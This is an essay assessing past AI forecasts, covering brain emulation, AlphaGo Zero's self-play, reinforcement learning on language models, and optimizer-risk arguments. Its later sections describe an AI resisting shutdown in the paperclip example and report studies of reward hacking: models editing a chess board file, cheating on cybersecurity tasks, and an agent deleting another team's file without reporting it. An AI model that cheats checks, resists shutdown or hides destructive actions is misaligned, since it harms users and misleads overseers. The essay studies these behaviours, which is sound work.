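Hanson's forecast of two to six decades puts the arrival of emulation between 2028 and 2068, so it is not yet late. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, found a significant chance that it would arrive before 2064 if it is feasible. Sarma and colleagues put that chance at about 50%, though they attribute the estimate to the 2008 plan.

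Brain mapping has advanced a great deal. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) estimate in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that the cost of reconstructing one neuron fell from about $16,500 for the original wiring diagram of the roundworm *C. elegans* to roughly $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. Researchers now have complete wiring diagrams of adult fruit flies, but in mice and humans they have reconstructed only about a cubic millimetre of brain each. The human sample is 0.00007% of a brain, and people have fully checked only 104 of its neurons.

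A wiring diagram leaves out much of what a brain model needs. Electron microscopes show the shapes of cells but little of the chemistry that determines how strongly a synapse acts. Recordings of live brains could supply some of the missing information, but nobody has yet recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. According to *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a summary of the report, the main barrier is a shortage of good experimental data rather than hardware or algorithms.

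The roundworm has only 302 neurons, and biologists published its wiring diagram in 1986. In 2011 David Dalrymple, who was working on a simulation of it, wrote that he would be extremely surprised if the problem were still open in 2020. *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains* (Asterisk, 2025) reports that it was still open. *Will Whole Brain Emulation Matter for the AI Transition*, a 2026 memo on LessWrong, describes a worm model called BAAIWorm as the most advanced simulation of a whole organism. It reproduces basic movements, but it can't learn and doesn't copy any individual worm. MindStudio's *What Is Brain Emulation*, a software vendor's blog post, makes grander claims for Eon Systems' running model of a fruit fly's brain. Researchers who build a model from a wiring map still have to guess at the chemistry that the map omits.

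The Allen Institute's *How Far Are We from a Human Brain Simulation* puts a human emulation a few decades away. Part of the reason is that the field has little money and few staff. Zanichelli and colleagues think that fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation, and the memo puts annual spending in the low tens of millions of dollars, compared with hundreds of billions for AI. Hanson anticipated a version of this problem in 2008, writing that few investors would tolerate a decade of losses. Language models are easier to fund because even a mediocre one can attract paying customers, while a half-finished emulation does no useful work.

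The 2023 LessWrong review of the debate judged Yudkowsky closer to right about whether AI or emulations would come first, because AI seemed well on its way and emulations looked as distant as they had in 2008. The reviewer treated this as weak evidence, since both men had allowed for a wide range of outcomes. Suppose Hanson gave hand-made AI a 40% chance of coming first and Yudkowsky gave it 75%. Neither stated such figures, but they would fit a modest disagreement. AI coming first would then be a surprise of 1.3 bits for Hanson and 0.4 bits for Yudkowsky, which favours Yudkowsky by slightly less than two to one.

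Even this may be generous to Yudkowsky. Hanson's summary of their shared assumptions listed emulation and direct hand-coding as the feasible approaches, and language models don't fit either well. Engineers write the program that trains a model, but much of the model's ability comes from training on human writing.

### Copies, skills and memory

Hanson was right that copying would be important. Developers train a language model once, at great expense, and can then run as many copies as they have chips for, each with all the skills of the original. For many tasks, running a copy also costs less than paying a person. For example, GPT-6 Astra's answers in the physics test cost far less than an expert's time.

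Emulations would be far more expensive to run than language models, at least initially. The LessWrong memo, whose author used Claude for many of the rough calculations, estimates that one emulation would need about 20,000 H100s, which are common AI data-centre chips, at a cost of $40,000 an hour. The same chips could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading language model. At five times human speed, which the memo gives as the plausible maximum with current connections between chips, an emulated physicist's eight-hour day would cost $64,000. Hanson expected large early savings, and some estimates of the computation needed to do the brain's work are about a thousand times lower than those for simulating it in detail. If the price fell by as much, the day would still cost $64.

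The economic effect of cheap copies depends on what each copy can do. An emulated accountant could do everything the accountant can do at a desk, including noticing that a client is upset or that a figure looks odd. Once the emulation cost less than the salary, an employer could give it the whole job, and much of Hanson's forecast of sudden economic change depends on this. Language models are less complete substitutes. GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all the physics problems but did far worse than ordinary people at judging everyday scenes. Employers can therefore give models many tasks but can't yet do without people for the rest of the same jobs.

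An emulation would also remember its work. If it spent Monday learning a company's accounts, it would know them on Tuesday, and its owner could then copy it with that experience included. A language model's weights normally stay fixed while it works, so it depends on written records instead. OpenAI now lets GPT-6 Astra keep notes when its working record fills up, and search the earlier parts of that record. This helps with long jobs, but reading notes about a job doesn't necessarily make the model better at it.

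Most brain simulations also have fixed connections, because researchers don't know the rules by which synapses change over hours and days. Drugs and small genetic differences can alter these rules and noticeably change how a person learns and feels. An emulation with slightly wrong rules might therefore be effectively drunk or insane, according to the memo. Lasting individual memory was one of the main advantages of emulations over language models, but it may also be one of the hardest parts of a brain to copy.

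### Speed

Forecasters often expected digital minds to think far faster than people. Yudkowsky, in *The Weak Inside View*, imagined replacing human engineers with better-designed minds running a million times faster, and argued that technological progress would have to speed up. Bostrom's example of a speed superintelligence ran at ten thousand times human speed, fast enough to finish a year of continuous human work in about 53 minutes.

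In OpenAI's timing simulations on OSWorld 2.0, the test of computer use, GPT-6 Astra took roughly 40 minutes per task, compared with roughly 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Bostrom's fast mind would do nine months of continuous work in 40 minutes. OpenAI doesn't report how long people take on these tasks, so Astra's speed-up over a person is uncertain. Astra would be 12 times faster than a person who needed eight hours for a task, but no faster than one who needed 40 minutes.

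Language models read and write much faster than people, but they lose some of this advantage when they click on something, wait, and look at the result. Emulations would have the same problem. To a mind running ten thousand times faster than a person's, a one-second wait for a web page would feel like almost three hours. Customers can already pay for more speed, as Hanson expected, but the range is very small. OpenAI's fast mode makes GPT-6 Astra up to twice as fast at twice the price.

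An emulation also probably could not run at anything like Bostrom's speed on present hardware. The memo assumes that a detailed simulation has to update its neurons every tenth of a millisecond of brain time, and that all the chips must finish one update before starting the next. At five times human speed, this leaves 20 microseconds per update. The calculations alone take about 11, so on these assumptions even ten times human speed, which leaves only 10, is impossible. At ten thousand times human speed, each update would have to finish in 10 nanoseconds, in which light travels three metres. The largest simulation so far, with 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,000 chips, ran at about 1/120 of real time in 2024. Specialised hardware could change these figures, but probably not by enough to allow a ten-thousandfold speed-up for a detailed model.

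Language models have gained more from working in parallel. In September 2026 Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists adapted for editing genes. The agents worked about 20,000 hours in total, which would take a person ten years at 2,000 hours a year, though an hour of an agent's work may be worth more or less than an hour of a person's.

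Parallel copies can't fully substitute for speed. If a share s of a job has to happen in sequence, N copies finish it faster by a factor of

1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

If 5% of a job can't be divided among copies (s = 5%), 950 copies finish it slightly less than 20 times faster than one worker would, whereas one worker running at 950 times the speed finishes it 950 times faster. Database search suits copies well because they can search different parts at the same time.

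How much the agents did by themselves is in dispute. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the result "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. According to CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026), he did not allege deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. The New York Times's *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reported Anthropic's September statement that it did not train Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team could not access them. In early October the function of the enzyme system was still unknown. If Mestre is right, the search still shows how much work copies can do in a day, but it is weaker evidence that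 they can choose what to look for.

### Language models as loose emulations

Defenders of the emulation forecast can reply that it came true in a different way. Ozyrus argues in *Welcome to the Decade of Em* that agents built from language models are the emulations Hanson failed to anticipate, and that companies will replace whole departments with fleets of them. Predicting what people write presumably requires capturing something of how they think, so on this view developers have made a rough copy of people in general without scanning anyone's brain.

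This explains why models have so much human knowledge, understand vague instructions and can play the part of a lawyer or a tutor. It also helps explain why they fit easily into work that people organised for one another. However, the success of copying is not evidence for the view, because developers could also have copied a hand-coded AI.

A language model is at most a simulation of a person, as Sandberg and Bostrom define the term. Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference between simulation and emulation with a model trained on somebody's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but a diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. If someone asked about a childhood event that the diary didn't mention, the model would probably make up a memory, while an emulation would either recall the event or report that it couldn't.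 Text from millions of writers adds a great deal of information about people in general, but still not enough about any one writer to determine the state of that person's brain.

The loose-emulation view also predicts the wrong mistakes. A physicist can tell whether a bookcase is full, and so could a copy of that physicist. Models learn such things badly, perhaps because people seldom write them down. If so, gaps in the training data explain the models' uneven abilities better than any likeness to a person does. Imitation also does not easily explain proofs that no mathematician had found. Reinforcement learning is a more plausible source of those, since it rewards whatever works, whether or not a person would do it.

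Language models don't seem to have changed Hanson's timetable. In *AI Risk, Again*, posted on Overcoming Bias in March 2023, he noted that ChatGPT had alarmed many people and restated his position. If past trends continue, he wrote, the world economy will probably enter a transition in the next few centuries, after which it may double every few months instead of every fifteen years. In a later debate he said that human-level AI could take a hundred years, judging by how quickly machines have been replacing human workers. That rate is a sensible measure for emulations, which would replace whole workers, but it will understate the progress of a system that can solve famous mathematical problems and still can't do all of a research assistant's job.

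## The forecast of specialised systems that need no human knowledge

A brain emulation would inherit everything its original had learned. In the 2010s, game-playing programs made a different kind of AI look likely, one that starts out knowing almost nothing and becomes superhuman at a task by practising it.

Games suit this kind of learning because a program can play itself millions of times, and the rules determine who won. Reinforcement learning produced programs that matched or beat strong human players at backgammon, Atari video games, Go, poker and StarCraft II. Researchers widely regarded Go as a grand challenge, yet programs went from losing to professionals to beating all of them in only about two years.

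### How AlphaGo Zero taught itself

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built the first AlphaGo partly from human knowledge. One of its networks learned to predict experts' moves and then improved through self-play. A version of this program beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in March 2016. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe its successor, AlphaGo Zero, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. DeepMind gave AlphaGo Zero the rules of Go but no human games.

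AlphaGo Zero has a single neural network with weights θ. For a board position s, it computes

(p, v) = f_θ(s)

where p gives a probability for each possible move and v estimates who will win, on a scale from −1 to +1. The weights start out random, so the first games are nonsense. The program then goes through a loop:

1. It searches. Before each move it runs 1,600 simulations, which takes about 0.4 seconds. A simulation follows the moves with the highest value of Q + U until it reaches a position that the search hasn't examined, and the network evaluates that position. Q is the average evaluation of the positions found so far beyond a move. U is a bonus proportional to p/(1 + N), where N counts how often the search has tried the move, so it favours promising moves that the search has neglected.
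2. It picks a move with a probability π that depends on how often the search visited it. These probabilities usually make for much stronger play than p alone, because the search has looked ahead.
3. When the game ends, the rules give the result, z = +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.
4. An algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce (z − v)² − Σ π log p, plus a small term that discourages large weights. This moves v towards the actual results and p towards the choices the search made.
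5. The improved network guides the next round of searches, which are then stronger too.

Pre-training a language model reduces a quantity of the same form as −Σ π log p. But a language model learns to imitate human writers, while AlphaGo Zero learns to imitate its own search, which always plays somewhat better than the network alone.

In three days the program played 4.9 million games against itself. After 36 hours it had overtaken the version that beat Lee, and after 72 hours it beat that version by 100 games to 0. A larger network, trained for 40 days, then won 89 games out of 100 against AlphaGo Master, which had learned partly from human data and had beaten top professionals 60–0 online.

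Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human games. It was better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught AlphaGo Zero defeated it within the first day of training. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered standard corner sequences that people had worked out over centuries, but later played previously unknown variations more often. It was slow to learn ladders, a capturing pattern that human beginners learn almost immediately.

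Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Learns to Learn Entirely on Its Own* (2017) described AlphaGo Zero's learning Go without human games as a more momentous achievement than beating the best human player. Within two months, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) extended the method to both games. In *AlphaGo Zero* (2017), Silver and Hassabis hoped that similar techniques would work for protein folding, saving energy and finding new materials.

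However, the method depends on an exact simulator. Without search during play, AlphaGo Zero's rating fell from 5,185 to 3,055, on a scale where a 200-point lead means winning three games in four. Search helps in Go because the program can compute exactly what position each move will produce. Nobody had such a simulator for proteins. AlphaFold, the DeepMind system that made the major advance in protein folding, learned from structures that experimenters had determined over decades.

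### What Yudkowsky and Hanson made of it

Yudkowsky drew a much wider conclusion in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, an October 2017 piece for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he worked. He pointed out that AlphaGo Zero had used nothing from the human tradition of Go and played better as a result. He thought this bore out his earlier claim to Hanson that "our accumulated skills are crap". If so, it undercut Hanson's expectation that the need for accumulated knowledge would keep any one AI project from getting far ahead of the others.

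Yudkowsky admitted that Go is a closed system and that AlphaGo was not a general AI. He also anticipated the objection that the real world contains many facts that are hard to discover from scratch. He argued that to defend Hanson's position, one would also have to assume that an AI couldn't quickly learn those facts from people, although people learn them from one another.

Hanson replied that he had always allowed for the discovery of more good tools like AlphaGo Zero. Computers have long been superhuman at sorting lists, and simple statistical methods make superhuman predictions across many subjects. His claim was about systems with abilities as broad as the world economy, which he expected to need complicated combinations of many tools.

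If both views allowed for a narrow champion, its arrival does little to decide between them. Hanson's reply is fair in that respect, but his readers in 2008 probably would not have expected a champion with no human knowledge of the game, so the result slightly favours Yudkowsky. DeepMind's program for StarCraft II, a war game with hidden information and far more possible actions, began by learning from human games, which is slight evidence for Hanson's view.

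### Cyc and the argument over content

Hanson and Yudkowsky had already argued in 2008 about whether AI mainly lacked knowledge, which they called content, or good design, which they called architecture. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects these exchanges. One of their test cases was Cyc, a huge database of facts that the AI researcher Douglas Lenat and his staff were entering by hand. Lenat had concluded from an earlier program, Eurisko, that AI systems learn slowly because they know so little. He wanted to give a machine enough knowledge to start reading and learning on its own.

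Cyc stores facts in formal logic. It records that Bob works as an engineer by linking the symbols for Bob and engineer with a relation called "works-as". An inference engine derives further facts from long chains of these statements, and the database eventually grew to about 25 million statements. Hanson found Lenat's reasoning sensible and Cyc's size and scope spectacular. He expected serious AI projects to import Cyc's database if knowledge was nearly as important as Lenat thought.

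Yudkowsky proposed testing a program by replacing every English name in it with a meaningless symbol and seeing what it could still do. Deep Blue would play chess exactly as before. He thought Cyc might still be able to count, but that most of its apparent knowledge of the world existed only in the minds of people who read the labels. By 2011 Hanson had conceded that Cyc might have too little content, or content in the wrong format.

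Besides citing Cyc, Hanson used a thought experiment to argue that content matters. If a group of people had better-designed brains but lived isolated in a forest, he said, ordinary people would still outcompete them because ordinary people have civilisation. Yudkowsky answered that other species had existed for millions of years longer than humans and had accumulated nothing comparable, because they lacked the architecture. These arguments are compatible, since a mind may need a good design to absorb knowledge and still be fairly useless without knowledge.

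Anyone who took Yudkowsky's 2017 remarks at face value would have expected the first broadly capable AI to have little use for human writing, but developers train language models on as much of it as they can get. Hanson's view did better on whether general AI could do without human content, though he was wrong about how a machine would acquire it. None of the leading models needed Cyc, which would have surprised anyone who shared his enthusiasm for it in 2008.

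Yudkowsky's argument about absorption has held up well. In weeks or months, a fairly simple learning algorithm takes in a large part of what people have written. Language models needed human knowledge, but acquiring it was not much of a barrier. They also turned out not to need the kind of labels that Lenat's staff supplied by hand. They start where Yudkowsky's test would leave Cyc. Each word or word fragment reaches the network as an arbitrary number, and the network has to learn from usage how it relates to the others.

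### Practice after reading

From late 2024, developers returned to a method closer to AlphaGo Zero's, but they applied it to models that had already learned from human text. They used verifiable rewards, which come from a program that checks the model's answers. In one common algorithm, the model attempts each problem several times, and training makes the attempts that score above the group's average more likely. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a base model this way, and the model developed effective reasoning habits that nobody had programmed in.

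A language model has to be pre-trained on human text before it can learn by practice, because without a success there is no reward to learn from. A Go program that plays at random against itself wins half its games, so it can learn from the start. But a network that writes random symbols has almost no chance of proving a theorem. Even if a proof were just 20 symbols from an alphabet of 100, the chance of writing it would be one in 10⁴⁰. Pre-training makes correct answers common enough for practice to begin.

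DeepMind's AlphaProof shows how small the share of human-written examples can be. According to *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025), it started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs that mathematicians had written over many years, then generated a hundred million more by working with a program that checks proofs. In 2024 it became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

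Language-model developers also came to rely more on training after pre-training, especially reinforcement learning. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI built its reasoning models o1 and o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of improvement came from training after pre-training. Kantrowitz (2026) reported in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* that the data supplier Scale AI was working mostly on reinforcement learning by February 2026. According to Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), the coding company Cursor disclosed that its Composer 1.5 model had used more computation for reinforcement learning than for pre-training.

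### How much ability comes from each

Spending on reinforcement learning doesn't reveal how much ability it adds. It might teach a model new things, or it might only make the model reliable at things it could already do occasionally. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to separate these possibilities by giving models many attempts at each problem. If a model has probability p of solving a problem on one attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is

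1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds only 2% of the time will therefore solve the problem within 128 attempts about 92% of the time.

Models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models on the first attempt, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. Some of the base models' correct answers could have been lucky guesses, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. They found at least one valid solution for most of these problems. They concluded that the training had made good reasoning more frequent without adding new kinds of reasoning, and had narrowed the range of problems the models could solve.

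Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, argue that making existing skills more reliable can create new abilities. If a problem has five steps and a model gets each one right 30% of the time, it solves the whole problem with probability 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. At 70% per step, it succeeds about 17% of the time. To test this, they trained models only on single operations in unfamiliar algebraic systems, then gave them problems of two to five operations. The trained models solved problems they couldn't solve before, and success on individual steps predicted success on whole problems fairly well. Some individual skills got worse, though, because the training maximised the average reward.

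Part of this dispute is about what to count as an ability. With 1,000 attempts, a model that succeeds 0.24% of the time would probably solve the five-step problem too, so a strict follower of Yue and colleagues could say it had the ability all along. That claim becomes far-fetched for long arguments. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes 50 steps in a row about once in 200 attempts, but a model that gets each step right 50% of the time would need about 10¹⁵ attempts. A research proof can have far more than 50 steps, and it is hard to see what it would mean to say a base model can write one if no feasible number of attempts would produce it.

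The most careful experiment suggests that both sides are right about different problems. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) trained tiny models from scratch so that they knew exactly what the training data contained. Pre-training covered arithmetic puzzles with 2 to 10 operations. On puzzles in that range, reinforcement learning improved the models' first attempts but not their score when they had 128 attempts. Reinforcement learning on puzzles with 11 to 14 operations, just beyond the pre-training range, produced real gains, including on puzzles with up to 20.

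They also varied the share of pre-training data that used a second kind of story for the puzzles. When the share was 0% or 0.1%, reinforcement learning failed to carry the skill over to those stories. At 1% it succeeded, even on the longest puzzles, although the pre-training examples had only two operations each.

These results make it misleading to ask what percentage of a model's ability comes from human text. The effects of the two kinds of training multiply more than they add, since practice achieves nothing unless the text has given the model a start. All three experiments used models far smaller than the leading ones, and they can't show how much practice can improve a model after that. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* argues that more reinforcement learning makes possible some tasks that no amount of extra thinking time would, but notes that the data on scaling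 it are thin. The famous proofs of 2026 make it likely that practice can take a model well past what people have written, at least in mathematics.

### The argument for learning from experience

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo work, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, think that human data will matter less and less. They argue that developers have used, or soon will use, most of the data good enough to improve a strong system. Existing writing also doesn't contain the theorems and technologies that people haven't discovered yet. Human ratings limit a system too, because raters will mark down good ideas that they fail to appreciate. A model trained 300 years ago to match experts' answers would have reasoned about physics in Newton's terms, and only experiments could have taken it beyond them.

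They want agents that learn continually over months or years and are rewarded based on the measured consequences of their actions. For example, a tutoring agent could learn from its pupil's exam results, and a health agent from its user's resting heart rate and sleep.

Silver and Sutton say the game-playing programs didn't lead directly to general AI because they solved closed problems with one precise reward, not open-ended problems in which success is hard to define. Human text supplied the missing breadth. They think the world offers plenty of signals to replace it, such as costs, sales and error rates. But these signals arrive slowly. AlphaGo Zero got about 19 results a second, while a language tutor may wait a term for one exam, and Silver and Sutton note that a drug trial can't be completed overnight.

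Silver and Sutton have since started companies to pursue the idea. Silver's was worth $5 billion by September 2026, according to Kahn's *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (2026). Sutton's is called Oak Lab. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he estimates that language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence.

### Where the forecast holds

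The forecast was correct for board games with exact rules. Programs can learn these games without studying games played by humans, and a program that learned only from human games would play worse.

The forecast was about half right for mathematics and programming. Practice against an automatic checker takes systems beyond the experts they learned from, as it did in Go. But the systems start with human text, and they no longer need to be specialised. For example, the unreleased Claude that improved the bound on the Riemann zeros is from the same family of models that people use to draft emails.

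Elsewhere the method has too few rewards. *SARL* (2026) calls this a "bottleneck of verifiability", since current training relies heavily on tasks with objective answers and automatic checkers. No program can tell whether a research question is worth asking or a chart is too cluttered, and models judged both poorly in Epoch's trials. But models also misjudge whether a book will fit on a shelf, which has a definite answer, so the lack of such answers can't explain every weakness. If people seldom write such things down, pre-training may leave too little for practice to build on, as with the puzzle stories that made up only 0.1% of the training data.

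## The forecast of an optimizer with a single goal

AlphaGo Zero searched for ways to achieve one goal, winning at Go, which its designers had fixed in advance. Well before DeepMind built it, Omohundro, Bostrom and Yudkowsky expected advanced AI of almost any design to work in roughly this way, but to pursue its goal across the whole world instead of within a game.

An optimizer in this sense has an objective U, which assigns a number to every possible outcome, and it takes the action a with the highest expected score:

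a* = argmax Σ P(o | a) U(o)

Here P(o | a) is the probability that action a leads to outcome o, and the sum runs over all outcomes. The optimizer gives no weight to anything U leaves out, so it will sacrifice any amount of those things for the slightest gain in U.

### Why a harmless goal might do harm

Omohundro (2009) argued in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a 2008 lecture, that even a chess-playing robot could be dangerous. Unless its designers took great care, it would stop people from unplugging it, break into other computers to copy itself, and steal resources, even if nobody programmed it to. A robot can't play chess while it is switched off, so the goal of playing good chess gives it a reason to stay on. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) reported that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble explaining this to friends.

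The argument assumes that an advanced AI will have something like a utility function U. Omohundro's reason comes from economics. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will pay to travel in circles without ever becoming better off by their own standards. An agent can provably avoid every such loss only if it acts as though it were maximizing the expected value of some U. Omohundro thought that an AI able to inspect and rewrite itself would remove its own inconsistencies and end up close to that ideal. Drexler later disputed the assumption, arguing that an intelligent system need not have goals of its own.

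Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, was more cautious about inconsistency. He noted that an agent whose beliefs break the rules of probability can lose money to a clever bookmaker, but has little reason to fix those beliefs if it doesn't expect to meet one. His case rests instead on the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with almost any final goal, and the instrumental convergence thesis, that some intermediate goals help with so many final goals that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them.

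These convergent subgoals include survival, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. An agent also has a reason to protect its final goal from change, because if it wants something else tomorrow, it will do less for what it wants today. Bostrom considered protecting the goal more basic than survival for software agents, which can copy themselves and may not care which copy continues.

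Neither thesis implies that bad behaviour is inevitable. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) defined drives as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom listed cases in which an agent would let its goals change or would not gather resources.

### The paperclip example

Bostrom's best-known case is an AI whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Suppose it runs a factory that makes a million a year and should last ten years. If the owners switch the AI off after one year, it will have made a million. If it spends a tenth of the first year's output on preventing this, it will make 9.9 million over the ten years. It therefore resists being switched off, although its goal does not include its own survival. For similar reasons, it would buy more steel, improve its software, and eventually take matter and energy that people need to live,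 since it considers people only as possible threats and raw material.

A modest goal may not limit the resources an AI uses. An AI told to make exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then use more resources to count them again and again. Each check adds less certainty than the last, but the AI has no reason to stop if checking has no downside and it has nothing better to do.

People have used the paperclip story to support two different claims. The first is that an AI will misunderstand its instructions and turn the planet into paperclips when its owner wanted a reasonable number. The second is that it will understand what the owner wanted and turn the planet into paperclips anyway, because its objective doesn't include the owner's wishes. Anyone who has used a language model has some evidence about the first claim, but the second is much harder to test.

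### Do models misread what people mean?

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, usually did what people intended even when they worded a request badly. Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that this should make Yudkowsky and his colleagues at MIRI, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger, more optimistic about controlling AI. He claimed that they had expected two difficulties, and that one had turned out to be much easier than they thought. He did not say they had believed that a superintelligence would fail to understand people.

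Barnett was concerned with the difficulty of writing down what people value in a form a machine can use. An AI might understand human values but lie about them or stay silent. GPT-4 answers when asked whether an outcome is good or bad, and Barnett thought its answers were approaching the quality of an average person's. Developers could in principle use those answers as the objective for another system. He granted that getting an AI to care about the objective would still be difficult.

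MIRI's writers replied that the hard part had always been making an AI care about human values. Soares did not particularly recall anyone arguing that an AI would find humanity too foreign to understand. He remembered people saying that of course it could read Wikipedia and work out what humans value, "but the hard bit is in making it care".

The original texts contain support for both sides:

- In Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, somebody wishes for their mother to be far from the centre of a burning building, and a genie grants the wish in a way that harms her. "You failed to ask for what you really wanted," Yudkowsky writes. He has since added a note denying that the essay is a parable about AI, which one reviewer of Barnett's post found implausible.
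- In a 2017 talk, Soares described the scene in *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse orders a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. He called this "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go, and explained that Mickey's objective had left out other things he cared about.
- Bensinger's essay *The genie knows but doesn't care* has a title that favours MIRI's reading. But the genie in it fails by following its programmed objective too exactly. Telling it in English to become friendly won't work, Bensinger writes, because "there's no ghost in the machine to know exactly what we mean".
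- MIRI's 2017 research agenda warns that it is not enough for a system to be "smart enough to figure out the intended goals", since someone must also build it to pursue them. The next paragraph calls writing out people's full intentions "implausible if not impossible, even for simple tasks", and proposes that machines learn them from data, as they learn to recognise cats.

Barnett is right that MIRI treated specifying the goal as a serious problem of its own, but MIRI correctly says it never thought specification was enough. The research agenda makes both points within a few lines. In it, MIRI also expected the solution to involve learning, which is how language models came to understand what people want.

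MIRI's writers were more clearly wrong about the order of events. In 2010 Yudkowsky praised a commenter's line that controlling Earth's destiny is "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". If that were true, by the time an AI understood instructions well, it would be too late to use that understanding to make it safe. Bensinger has acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky did not expect AI to handle language as well as GPT-4 does before it could match people at science in general.

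A year later, Barnett restated his point more simply. He wrote that around 2015, people who worried about AI commonly imagined that it would follow a slightly flawed goal to its logical extreme, which language models typically don't do. Later models fit his description even better. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra fills in routine gaps in a request from context, asks a question when the answer could change the result, and waits for the user before a consequential decision.

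Language models in ordinary use still show some of the overreach that this forecast predicted. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from the website Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 complaints about AI agents from public posts. An AI classifier labelled 43% of the complaints as overeagerness and rated 3% of the whole collection as severe. Nobody has verified the complaints, and they can't be turned into a failure rate without knowing how many tasks went well. They do suggest that models often do too much when they misjudge what a user wants.

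A stronger reply to Barnett is that errors in a model's judgement matter more the harder a system searches. Suppose a model is seriously wrong about how good or bad an outcome is in one case out of a million. Someone who asks it to compare ten ordinary plans will almost certainly never notice. An optimizer that uses the same judgements to search a billion plans will find about a thousand that the model misjudges, and it will choose one of these if it has the highest score. Judgement that is good enough for an assistant might therefore be disastrous as the objective of a powerful optimizer. Barnett's evidence comes from models that don't search like this when they answer a request, but reinforcement learning does search, since it tries an enormous number of behaviours over a long training run and strengthens those that score well.

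### Understanding the rules and breaking them

Reward hacking means satisfying the check on a task while defeating its purpose. Omohundro described a version of it in 2008. If a chess robot's objective is to maximize its internal count of victories, it can stop playing and raise the count directly. He thought designers could avoid this by defining the objective as what they want to happen in the world. Developers who train models with verifiable rewards can rarely do that. They reward a model when the program it writes passes the tests, which is like rewarding the robot for its count.

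In 2018, *The fantasies around basic AI drives* argued that Omohundro's robot was impossible by definition, because a chess program's goal has meaning only among the moves that its designers let it search. No amount of computing power would lead such a program to act outside the game. This is true of AlphaGo Zero, but a language model that can use a computer can also edit the file that stores the board. In 2025 the research group Palisade gave language models access to a computer and told them to win against a chess engine they couldn't beat. According to Ward (2026), in *You cannot allow an AI to break the law*, OpenAI's o3 never won fairly and tampered with the game in 88% of its runs, for example by editing the board file. The earlier o1-preview tried something similar in 36% of 123 runs.

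"Win" doesn't explicitly rule out editing the file, so this could be a misunderstanding. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) removed most of that ambiguity in a cybersecurity experiment. It gave 22 models 23 tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 runs. Without a warning, models cheated in 33.0% of runs, mostly by finding published solutions or reading the answer from the testing software. Under the strictest instructions, which listed the forbidden behaviour and said that cheating meant automatic failure, the rate fell to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating. Four models appeared to cheat more after a warning, but some of that may be chance, since each model had only 23 runs under each set of instructions.

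The models cheated about three quarters less when told not to. A system that cared only about its score, and expected to get away with cheating, would have ignored the instructions, while one that cared only about the user's wishes would have stopped cheating entirely.

The UK's AI Security Institute reported in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it had found cheating in all of its capability tests. According to CyberScoop, fewer than half of the models called the rule-breaking wrong when users challenged them about it. The institute found no relation between how capable a model was and how readily it cheated, and blamed training methods.

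Newer models differ greatly in how much they cheat. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan began publishing tests in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The cheating test has 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). An agent cheats if it tampers with the scoring, reaches the goal in a way that undermines it, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one run, an agent told to free storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

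| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
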